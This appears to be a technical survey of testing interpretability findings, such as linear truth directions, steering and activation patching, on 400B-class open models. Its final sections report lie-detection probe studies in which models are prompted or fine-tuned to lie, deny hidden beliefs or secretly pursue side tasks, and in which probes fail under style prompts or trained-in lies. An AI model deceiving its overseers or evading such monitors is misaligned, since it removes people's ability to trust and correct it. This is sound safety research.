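# Testing small-model interpretability findings on open language models of 400 billion parameters

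## The models, the measurements and what counts as a replication

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a trained neural network. Researchers record a network's intermediate values, change some of them, and try to work out from the effects how the network produces its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a fairly high standard: understanding a mechanism should let someone predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal.

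Most of what the field knows about language models comes from small ones, with a few billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights). The largest models with downloadable weights now have more than a trillion. A finding about how a 7-billion-parameter model represents truth or refuses a harmful request helps us understand larger models only if it also holds for them, and no theorem guarantees that it does. The interesting cases are therefore the 400B-class open models, which have roughly 400 billion parameters or more and downloadable weights, so anyone can in principle examine their internals.

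### What a transformer adds up

The models are transformers, which receive text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer of the model in turn adds another vector to it. The running total at a token position is called the residual stream. It has 4,096 numbers per position in Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, and 16,384 in Llama-3.1-405B.

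Inside a layer, attention heads act first. They are the only parts that move information between token positions: a head takes a weighted average over the current position and the earlier ones, then multiplies the result by a matrix the model has learned. A feed-forward block then works on each position separately. In notation adapted from Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, who leave out the normalisation steps for simplicity, layer $\ell$ computes

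$$z_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell} + \sum_k \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{\ell,k}\, W^{\ell,k}\, h_j^{\ell}, \qquad h_i^{\ell+1} = z_i^{\ell} + \psi^{\ell}(z_i^{\ell}).$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters the layer, $k$ runs over the heads, the attention weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one over $j$, and $\psi$ is the feed-forward block. Unrolling the equation shows that, at any depth, the stream equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier heads and feed-forward blocks have added. Most of the methods rely on this. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026), a study of how vision-language models represent distance, uses it by setting one component's output to zero and measuring what changes downstream.

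Heads and layers are convenient units, but they may be the wrong ones. Sharkey and colleagues point to evidence that a single head can do several unrelated jobs and that some representations may span several layers. "The same head" therefore has no obvious meaning in a larger model, and researchers have to search for a head, or a group of heads, that performs the same function.

Layer numbers also aren't comparable between models with different numbers of layers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes an intervention at layer 40, which leaves half the network to act on the change. Llama-3.1-405B has 126 layers, so intervening at layer 40 there leaves more than two thirds. The usual fix is to match layers by relative depth, the layer's index divided by the number of layers, which gives layer 63 in the 405B model. This assumes that a longer model stretches the same stages of processing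 over more layers, but it could just as well repeat a late stage or add new ones. A careful experiment at 405B would therefore test a range of layers instead of relying on the conversion.

### Four tools

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read some property from a model's internal activations. The researcher runs the model on labelled inputs, such as true and false statements, saves the stream $h$ at one layer and position, and fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for one class and negative for the other. Accuracy on new inputs is the relevant measure, because training accuracy becomes less informative as the stream widens. With 16,384 coordinates and a thousand training prompts, some $w$ will separate the classes perfectly under almost any labelling, even a random one.

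Probing layer by layer is standard practice. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, names the residual stream as the most common target and lists standardised comparison of layers as an advantage of using a fixed type of probe. That advantage mostly does not extend to comparisons between models. *From Recovery to Drop-off* cautions that a difference in linear probe scores between two models confounds how much of a property each one represents with how linearly each one stores it. A drop in probe accuracy from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.1-405B could mean that the larger model has lost the information, which seems unlikely, or that it stores the information in a form a linear probe cannot detect.

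The difference-in-means direction needs no fitting at all. Given a set $P$ of inputs with some property and a contrasting set $N$,

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x),$$

with every $h(x)$ taken at the same layer and the same kind of token position. Researchers often rescale $v$ to length one. It ignores how the activations scatter around their averages, which a probe can take into account, and in exchange it has nothing to overfit except the choice of examples. That choice matters a good deal: if the sentences in $P$ also run longer than those in $N$, length ends up in $v$ too.

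Steering uses such a vector to change behaviour. While the model runs, the researcher replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

at a chosen layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and the sign of the push. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* the vector is the mean activation on items where the model derailed minus the mean on the others, and the addition happens at every token position during generation. The set-up has a control worth copying at large scale, a run with $\alpha = 0$. Any difference between that run and the original responses must come from the software and the copy of the weights that served the model, and large models tend to run on more elaborate software.

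The strength $\alpha$ has no natural unit. A push of length 8 would be large if a model's stream vectors typically had length 20, but negligible if they typically had length 400. A replication that copies $\alpha$ unchanged from a small model may fail for this reason alone. Steering also usually happens at a single layer. *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) criticises the field for judging success almost entirely by the model's output and rarely checking whether the internal state moved as intended.

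*Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) uses a probe at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, to predict where objects sit in space. A good probe score shows only that the positions can be decoded, and the model might not use them. The experiment therefore adds a vector along the probe's axis and, as a control, a vector of the same size in a direction the probe cannot read. The first vector shifted the internal readout as predicted, and the control did not match it (the paper reports 90% against chance, over 15 object and scene pairs per condition). This is better evidence than the probe score alone, but it doesn't show that the model's written output changes.

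Activation patching, also called interchange intervention, replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run to see what the output depends on. For example, the first prompt could be "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and the second could be the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary". The next word should be "Mary" after the first prompt and "John" after the second. The score is how much the model prefers "Mary" over "John", say +4 on the first prompt and −4 on the second. The experimenter then reruns the second prompt, but overwrites the residual stream at one layer and one token position with the vector saved from the first. If the score rises from −4 to +3, the patch has recovered seven eighths of the gap, and that position carries most of what distinguishes the two sentences at that layer. If the score stays at −4, that position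 is irrelevant to the distinction at that layer.

The ends of the resulting map are predictable. Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only at the second name, so patching that position fully restores the answer. After the last layer, only the final position affects the prediction, so patching that position also fully restores it. The useful results come from the layers in between, which show where the information moves from the second name to the final position.

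The computation needed for patching also grows quickly with model size. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all, and Llama-3.1-405B has 126 layers of 128, or 16,128. Testing every head one at a time in the larger model takes about sixteen times as many runs, and each run goes through fifty times as many parameters, so the total computation is roughly 800 times greater. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a general pattern in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, in which methods that need little computation, such as probes, give coarse answers, while fine-grained methods can need more resources than is practical for the largest models.

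### Three models and two meanings of size

Llama-3.1-405B is the simple case. It is dense, meaning that every weight is used to process every token, and it has two smaller versions, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which makes it the natural model for studying effects of scale.

DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its feed-forward layers are divided into many separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. According to *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion, about one eighteenth, are active per token. The first three of its 61 layers have no experts. In each of the other 58, the router chooses 8 of 256 experts, and shared expert capacity also processes every token. In total,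 464 of the 14,848 routed experts process each token. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model released in January 2025, has the same architecture but was trained differently, so an experiment on R1 tests the same architecture with different learned behavior.

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. It serves as the nearest case below the 400B class.

The gap between active and total parameter counts has been widening. Modular, which makes model-serving software, lists 41 billion active parameters out of 675 billion for Mistral Large 3. *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), a page by the hosting company Phala, lists 49 billion active out of 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's newer model.

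| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |

The total parameter count decides how much memory the model needs, and the active count decides roughly how much computation each token takes. Neither is obviously the right measure of size for a question about internal representations. Ability doesn't closely follow either count. Klagges and colleagues cite Mixtral-8x7B, which has 46.7 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and matched the dense 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. If a finding holds in a dense 70B model but fails in DeepSeek-V3, it has failed in a model almost ten times as large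 by total parameters but about half as large by active parameters. A trend line plotted against model size can therefore slope up or down depending on which count is used, so comparisons within a dense family are much easier to interpret.

A mixture-of-experts architecture affects some interpretability tools more than others. The residual stream works the same way as in a dense model, so probes and difference-in-means directions work unchanged. The arithmetic of steering is also the same, although steering can change which experts the router picks. Barez and colleagues note that a patch in one expert layer may change the choice of experts in later layers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the patched activation from the effect of the rerouting. Methods that single out neurons or whole feed-forward blocks are affected most, since a given block may not run on the next prompt.

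### Who can run the experiment

In 2024, hardware and engineering kept most researchers away from models of this size. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) took 184 papers from an earlier survey of interpretability research, noted the largest open-weight model each one studied, and looked up that model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, that model scored below 40%, although much better open models were available. Because the count uses the largest model in each paper, it overstates, if anything, how capable the models studied were. However, some scores were interpolated, and the selection of papers reflects any biases in the earlier survey. The results are still a fair picture of 2023 and early 2024, but they don't cover later work.

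The same paper explains the reluctance. A laboratory with high-end graphics processors can handle models of up to about 70 billion parameters. A 530-billion-parameter model needs a terabyte of graphics processor memory at 16 bits per weight, spread over several machines, and the experimenter's code must work with whatever scheme splits the model among them. Quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, reduces the memory needed but may degrade the results.

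Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built two tools in response. NNsight is a programming library that records an experiment ("save this activation, overwrite that one") as a graph without running it. The researcher can then run the graph locally or send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US-funded service that keeps large models loaded for many users at once. For a model such as Llama-3.1-405B, every machine holding a slice of the weights receives the whole graph, runs its part, and passes the results to one machine, which collects them. NDIF sends back only what the researcher asked to save. In their timings on models of up to 66 billion parameters, running remotely added a roughly constant delay and was faster than running locally from about 3 billion parameters upward.

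By 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B among the models that users can inspect and modify remotely, with others available on demand. NDIF's *Get Started* also lists "DeepSeek-R1 models", which could mean the small distilled versions, the full 671-billion-parameter model, or both. A third party's copy of NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* marks the full DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-405B as "warm" and the 8B and 70B Llamas as "hot", which presumably means ready at once. The 405B listing is solid, but the 671B listing is only probable because a third party's copy is weak evidence. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the funded hardware is open for research and teaching to users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Others can run the NNsight software on their own machines.

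Researchers also have more software to choose from. In 2024 Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described vLLM, a widely used program for serving large models, as giving no access to a model's internals. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents a plug-in that lets users steer a model and capture its hidden states inside vLLM. Klagges and colleagues had already served 671-billion-parameter models with unmodified vLLM on a cluster of eight processors, so in principle a group with one such cluster could now steer DeepSeek-V3. A smaller obstacle is that every model family names and arranges its parts differently. *nnterp* (2025) offers one interface for many architectures and still runs the original published code, so a failed replication cannot be blamed on a mistake in rebuilding the model.

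It is harder to establish whether researchers are using this access to study the largest models. NDIF claims more than 1,000 research citations but does not break them down by model size. Among the newer very large models, the DeepSeek line has been the subject of at least one close study, which examined weights rather than activations. Klagges and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3-0324, a March 2025 revision of V3, with R1, tensor by tensor, and then blended the two. Blends usually closed off a separate reasoning passage, as R1 does, once the R1 fraction reached 0.504, and generally did not below that point. A hybrid that took only its routed experts from R1 scored at about R1's level on their tests with some 40% fewer output tokens. The study provides evidence about where a 671-billion-parameter model stores its reasoning, but it does not repeat any of the small-model findings about truth,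 refusal or recall.

The other model lines have also reached this size range. NRP's *Available Models*, the catalogue of a shared academic computing platform, includes a 397-billion-parameter Qwen, GLM-5 at 744 billion and a Kimi model at one trillion. Mistral Large 3 is in the same range. Someone may already have examined these models' activations, since the weights are public and any group with enough processors could do it. The Kimi team has proposed attention residuals, which could complicate such work. *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* describes them as letting a layer attend directly to the outputs of earlier blocks and add what it selects. In a model built that way, overwriting the stream at layer 60 would no longer block all influence from earlier layers, so the standard interpretation of a patching experiment would fail.

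### Three kinds of replication

A replication on a larger model cannot reuse the vector or neurons that demonstrated a finding in a small one. A steering vector from Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, but the residual stream of the 405B model has 16,384. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate their software by setting three neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to a high value, which changes the model's continuation of "The truth is the" from "truth" to "lie". The indices of those neurons don't identify equivalent neurons in the 405B model. Replicators must instead repeat the method and decide whether to rescale the layer, the strength $\alpha$ and the number of heads to select. Two teams can make those decisions differently in good faith and report opposite results.

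The cleanest kind of replication applies the same method to a larger model from the same family. Barbero and colleagues did this for attention sinks (tokens, usually the first, that receive most of a head's attention). Their theory predicted stronger sinks in larger models, and they used the same measure and threshold on the Llama 3.1 models up to 405B. The measure is a share of all heads, so it does not rise merely because a larger model has more heads. Models in a family have the same maker and a broadly similar training recipe, so scale is the most likely cause of any difference between them. However, agreement among three Llama models may reflect something Meta does.

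Running the same method on another family avoids that weakness, but the results are harder to interpret. Going from Llama to DeepSeek-V3 changes the training data, the tokens, the feed-forward design and both kinds of size at once. A replication that succeeds despite all these changes is impressive, but a failure has too many possible causes. The cheapest way to narrow them down is to run the experiment on a small member of the new family as well. If the effect is missing there too, scale is not the cause. The most extreme replications of this kind use architectures other than transformers. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering vectors and knowledge editing, among other techniques, to some of these "with varying success".

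Often the original method needs too much compute or does not fit the larger model, so researchers test the same claim with a modified method. The results can then be hard to interpret, as work on merging models shows. Earlier researchers who merged models of 14 and 32 billion parameters found it difficult to shorten a reasoning model's answers without hurting its reasoning. Klagges and colleagues succeeded at 671 billion parameters, but they also changed the merging rule and used a mixture-of-experts model. Their result shows that shortening the answers this way is possible, but not whether scale contributed. A change of method can also weaken the claim being tested. If patching showed that a 7B model uses a representation, a good probe score at 405B shows only that the larger model has it.

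Barez and colleagues cite recent work calling for interpretability to produce falsifiable and reproducible claims. For replication at this scale, that means stating in advance which layers, strengths and prompts the test will cover and what outcome would count as failure. An experiment that meets this standard and finds nothing is a null result. In the literature on 400B-class models, null results are easy to confuse with experiments that nobody has run, because both leave a blank in a table.

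## Linear truth directions

A truth direction is a vector in the residual stream along which a model's activations on true statements separate from its activations on false ones. If one vector did this for geography, arithmetic and translation, a researcher could check which statements a model represents as true without relying on its answers. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), the starting point for much later work, studied three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and argued that larger models represent truth more abstractly. Other groups have since run related probes on models of up to a trillion parameters, but to test whether the model is lying rather than whether a statement is true.

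### How to find the direction

The method starts from short statements that are clearly true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". Each main dataset uses one template and covers one topic: which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means in English, or which of two numbers is larger. Its true and false statements therefore differ in little besides truth. Other datasets insert "not" or join two statements with "and" or "or". Three messier datasets from earlier papers serve as harder tests.

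A probe may pick up how probable a sentence is rather than whether it is true. "Paris is in France" is both true and probable. Negation breaks this link, because Llama-2-70B still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Truth and the model's log probability correlate at 0.95 over the affirmative Spanish statements and at −0.89 over the negated ones. Marks and Tegmark also built a control set of 10,000 non-factual texts, each ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely.

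In "The Geometry of Truth", Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to choose which activation to study. Their prompt gave two labelled examples and then asked for a label on "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". In Llama-2-13B, this affected the answer at three groups of positions: the city name, the end of the statement with its full stop, and the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms. Information about the whole sentence would naturally sit in the second group, so they took the residual stream over the full stop, at layer 15 in the 13B model. The largest Llama 2 model gathers information there in a more context-dependent way, which hints that even the position may need to be chosen again at 405B.

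Let $x$ be such an activation, with the dataset's mean subtracted. A logistic probe computes

$$p_{\mathrm{LR}}(x) = \sigma(w^\top x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training picks the $w$ that makes the true/false labels most probable. The alternative, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing, takes the difference-in-means direction between true and false statements:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p_{\mathrm{mm}}(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x), \qquad p_{\mathrm{mm}}^{\mathrm{iid}}(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x).$$

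The last version is for test data of the same kind as the training data. $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations around their class means.

A toy case shows why the two probes can disagree. Suppose truth moves the activation by $\tau = \pm 1$ along the first of two axes, while an unrelated property, perhaps sentence length, adds a random amount $c$ to both, so that $x = (\tau + c,\, c)$. The class means differ by $(2, 0)$, along the axis that truth moves. But the direction $(1, -1)$ separates the classes perfectly, since $(\tau + c) - c = \tau$, so logistic regression will approach this direction even though it is the wrong one to push the activation along. The mass-mean probe multiplies by $\Sigma^{-1}$ to get much the same classification boundary, while keeping $\theta$ as the candidate truth direction.

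The last step tests whether the model uses the direction. The experimenter scales $\theta$ so that adding it to the average false statement gives the probe output of the average true one, adds it to the middle group of activations while the model reads a false statement, and asks for the label. Let $PD$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$, with a superscript for true or false statements and a star for runs with the intervention. The normalised indirect effect is

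$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}.$$

If the model scores −0.8 on false statements and +0.8 on true ones, and the intervention lifts the false ones to +0.4, the effect is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. An effect of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. The reverse experiment subtracts $\theta$ from true statements.

### Llama 2 at three sizes

Some evidence that larger models represent truth more abstractly comes from Marks and Tegmark's plots of activations along the directions in which they vary most (principal component analysis). In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the sentence contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false comparisons separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, both kinds of statement separated in the same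 direction.

Something similar happens across the layers of Llama-2-13B. True and false city statements and their negations first separate along opposite directions, then along perpendicular ones, and finally along aligned ones. A comparison between model sizes therefore depends on the layer chosen in each model, and badly matched layers could make a large model's truth directions look like a small model's.

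Probes also transferred better in the larger models. At 13B and 70B, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy with every probing technique tested. However, mass-mean probes trained on cities and their negations transferred poorly at 70B, and the authors could not explain why.

The causal test covers only the 13B and 70B models. All the numbers below are effects on Spanish translation statements, which the first two training sets don't cover.

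| Training data | Probe | 13B, false→true | 13B, true→false | 70B, false→true | 70B, true→false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Number comparisons, both kinds | Logistic | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Number comparisons, both kinds | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
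| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

At 13B, a logistic probe trained on number comparisons classified translations almost perfectly, but pushing activations along its direction had almost no effect. Probes alone at 405B may therefore not show whether a direction affects the model's output.

Size helped most where the 13B effect was weak. The best mass-mean direction, from cities and negations, had already reached 0.85 and 0.97 at 13B and did not improve at 70B. The control result is more troubling. At 70B, a mass-mean direction from likely and unlikely text, which has nothing to do with facts, turned false statements "true" with an effect of 0.68, about as well as directions from the factual data. Marks and Tegmark suspect this happened because truth and probability have a correlation of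 0.95 on these test statements. Repeating the test on negated translations, where the correlation reverses, would help to check that explanation. For turning true statements "false" at 70B, the control direction had an effect of only 0.27, compared with 0.95 or more for the factual directions in the table.

### Negated statements and a second direction

Earlier truth probes failed on sentences containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with a second direction. They modelled the activation of statement $j$ on topic $i$ as

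$$\hat a_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the topic's mean activation, $\tau$ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated statements. They found the general truth direction $t_G$ and the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ by least squares, from balanced sets of affirmative and negated statements.

Under this model, going from false to true shifts an affirmative statement by $2(t_G + t_P)$ and a negated one by $2(t_G - t_P)$. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the first shift. How it fares on negated ones depends on the dot product of the two,

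$$4\,(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = 4\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right).$$

If the two vectors are equally long, the shifts are perpendicular and the probe is useless on negations. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe gets negations backwards. If $t_G$ is longer, the probe partly transfers to them. This would explain the three stages that Marks and Tegmark saw across the layers of Llama-2-13B, if $t_P$ shrinks relative to $t_G$ in later layers.

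In Llama-3-8B, $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfect ranking in reverse. The AUROC for $t_P$ was near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones. Adding "and" statements, "or" statements and German translations did not produce a third important direction. But $t_G$ and $t_P$ cover most of the truth-related variation only after averaging over statements. In the raw activations, the first two components account for about 10% of the variance, and city statements stayed separable even with both removed, so topic-specific cues remain.

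Their classifier projects an activation onto $t_G$ and onto a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, then fits a logistic probe to the two projections. On unseen topics it was no more accurate than ordinary logistic regression (93.9% against 94.6%). It did better on lies that Llama-3-8B told in role-play, for example as an estate agent hiding termites. On 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful replies, its accuracy was 93.8%, compared with 90.5% for the mass-mean probe and 79% for logistic regression.

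The classifier's failures often came from its threshold. It mislabelled about 200 city statements, all of them false, even though true and false city statements separated perfectly along $t_G$. Accuracy can therefore understate how well a direction separates true from false statements, so a replication at large scale should also report AUROC.

Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in six models, the largest being Gemma-2-27B, and left open whether it holds in larger ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that the affirmative and general truth directions become more consistent with each other as models grow more capable, which means that $t_P$ matters less in the formula. This fits the Llama 2 70B results and suggests that a very capable model might need only one direction for both affirmative and negated statements.

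### Lie detection above 400 billion parameters

Nobody seems to have published a truth-direction test on Llama-3.1-405B, though one could be in an appendix. Llama-2-70B is still the largest model tested with the original method, which uses matched statements and an intervention. Existing work on models above 400 billion parameters tests lie detection, which is different from testing for a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark explicitly excluded deception from their definition of truth, and they count a model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly as compliant.

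*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports the broadest test, on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Most earlier evidence came from Llama-3.3-70B or weaker models, and a test by other researchers on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had gone badly. Each model answered trivia questions under 64 system prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, for about 5,000 samples. The test included only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

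Their first probe, the Apollo probe, follows a 2025 design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It is trained on factual sentences placed after honest or dishonest system prompts, reads one layer of the residual stream, and averages its score over the tokens of the answer. The second, Did-You-Lie, reads the token at which the model answers "yes" or "no" to a follow-up question about whether it lied. Each probe's threshold is set so that 1% of ordinary replies would trigger it. Performance is reported as balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and of honest answers classified correctly, where chance is 0.5. The ability score in the table is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of model capability.

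| Model | Ability index | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GLM-5 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 47 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 42 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
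| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The top five rows are 400B-class models, and the Apollo probe works on all of them, with scores from 0.84 to 0.94. A probe on the residual stream can therefore distinguish prompted lying from honesty in a DeepSeek-V3-type mixture-of-experts model. The separation may not be linear, however, because the probe was selected by validation performance from a search over layers and three kinds of classifier, one of them a small neural network.

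Cooney and colleagues report that all four of their detectors perform better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. For the Apollo probe, most of that improvement comes at the lower end of the ability range. It averages 0.79 on the ten models with an ability index below 20 and 0.88 on the eleven with an index of 42 or more. Within the second group, it does no better on the top five models than on the other six. Parameter count predicts the probe's score even less well. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the probe scores 0.89 at 4B, 0.95 at 27B, 0.88 at 35B and 0.86 at 122B.

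In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the safety organisation FAR.AI trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts labelled for whether the model states something it has reason to believe false. Their nine models include Qwen3.5-397B, which has 17 billion active parameters, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3. Their linear probe fits logistic regressions to layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth and averages over the layers that trained well.

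One test used politically sensitive questions on which Chinese models often give false answers. Every probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Another test used a hint to push the model away from an exam answer that it had given ten times out of ten without the hint. The probe then had to detect the insincere answers. From Qwen3.5-9B upward, the most elaborate probe was close to perfect, but so was a baseline that compares the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" when asked about the answer. The probe therefore adds little on that test, because the model's output is already enough to identify the insincere answers.

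In a test of whether an agent was secretly pursuing a side task, the linear probe scored 0.89 on Kimi K3, while a small neural network reading the same positions scored 0.94 and probes that read many tokens and layers together scored 0.98. On the larger models of the other two families, all four probe types scored within 0.05 of each other. One case doesn't establish a trend, but it is a reason to run a nonlinear probe alongside the linear one at this scale.

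### What a lie probe picks up

A probe's high score on prompted lying may have little to do with truth. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Google's Gemma 3 models at 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. On the simplest dataset, where only the system prompt separates honest from deceptive runs, AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size. But in 29 to 41% of the "deceptive" runs, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. At 4B and 27B, the sizes Kumar checked, the probe scored these runs just like real lies, so it was detecting the instruction. The Apollo probe in the 31-model study is also trained on contrasting system prompts, so its scores on the 400B-class models are open to the same doubt.

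Probes transferred poorly between kinds of lying. Kumar used three datasets (instructed lies, role-play, and answers that contradict the model's own belief) and tested each probe on the other two. The six cross-tests averaged 0.53 at 1B, 0.55 at 4B, 0.58 at 12B and 0.42 at 27B, so transfer did not improve with model size. At 27B, the probe for instructed lies scored 0.147 on contradicted beliefs, meaning it mostly ranked them backwards, as a truth direction found on affirmative statements can do with negated ones.

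Kumar concludes that no single direction encodes deception, partly because a probe on the first principal component reaches only 0.61 to 0.80. This is a weak argument, since an ordinary logistic probe also uses a single direction and reaches 0.998 on the same data. The component with the most variance is not the one that separates the classes. The failed transfers are better evidence. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) also support Kumar's conclusion in *Caught in the Act*. By repeatedly finding and removing a direction, they counted between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception in models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

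In one of Kumar's experiments, telling the model to write in styles such as pirate, poet or robot cut the probe's average AUROC to 0.485 at 27B, lower than at any smaller size. In a later experiment, the same kind of plain probe averaged about 0.92 on the same styles at 27B. The difference Kumar names is that the later experiment used layer 34 instead of 27. The 4B score also rose, from 0.76 to about 0.91, so something else may have changed too. The first experiment alone would have suggested that the probe fails on larger models. Training the probe on four of the styles raised its 27B average on the other four to 0.98.

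Lies that researchers deliberately train into a model are even harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two 27B Qwen models to hold hidden beliefs or habits and deny them, for example knowing the user's gender. The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy dropped from 0.85 to 0.52 on these models. Its AUROC dropped less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the failure comes from the threshold. The probe also performed at chance when a system prompt, with no fine-tuning, told the model to hide the user's gender. Hollinsworth and colleagues later used a small transformer as the probe and reached AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of eight models with trained-in lies. All of the fine-tuned models have 27 billion parameters, and neither study planted a hidden belief in a 400B model. The evidence on trained lying at that size comes from the politically sensitive questions, which models answer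 falsely because of their developers' training. The probes still performed well there on the largest models, including Qwen3.5-397B, although the larger Qwen models gave fewer false answers.

### Extrapolating from three sizes

The evidence for the Llama 2 trend comes from three sizes of one model family, and the causal evidence from only two. Going from 70 to 405 billion parameters is a 5.8-fold increase, slightly larger than the increase from 13 to 70 billion, so a forecast for Llama-3.1-405B extrapolates far beyond the data. Several of the measurements are also already near their maximum. The best true-to-false effects at 70B are about 1, so at 405B they could only stay level or fall.

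The claim makes more sense as a threshold, with Llama 2 models beginning to represent truth in a way that spans topics somewhere between 7 and 70 billion parameters. This threshold depends on the task. Boxo and colleagues tested deception probes on honest and deceptive arguments and found accuracy at chance on 1.5B models and at 70 to 80% above 7B. Kumar's probes detected instructed lies almost perfectly at 1B.

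In Llama 2, larger models were also more capable, but among newer models a smaller one can be more capable than a larger one. The Apollo probe does better on Qwen3.5-4B (0.89) than on Llama-3.3-70B (0.84), and Qwen3.5-4B also has the higher ability index. If the results depend on ability rather than size, Llama-3.1-405B, a 2024 model, should behave more like Llama-3.3-70B than like GLM-5.

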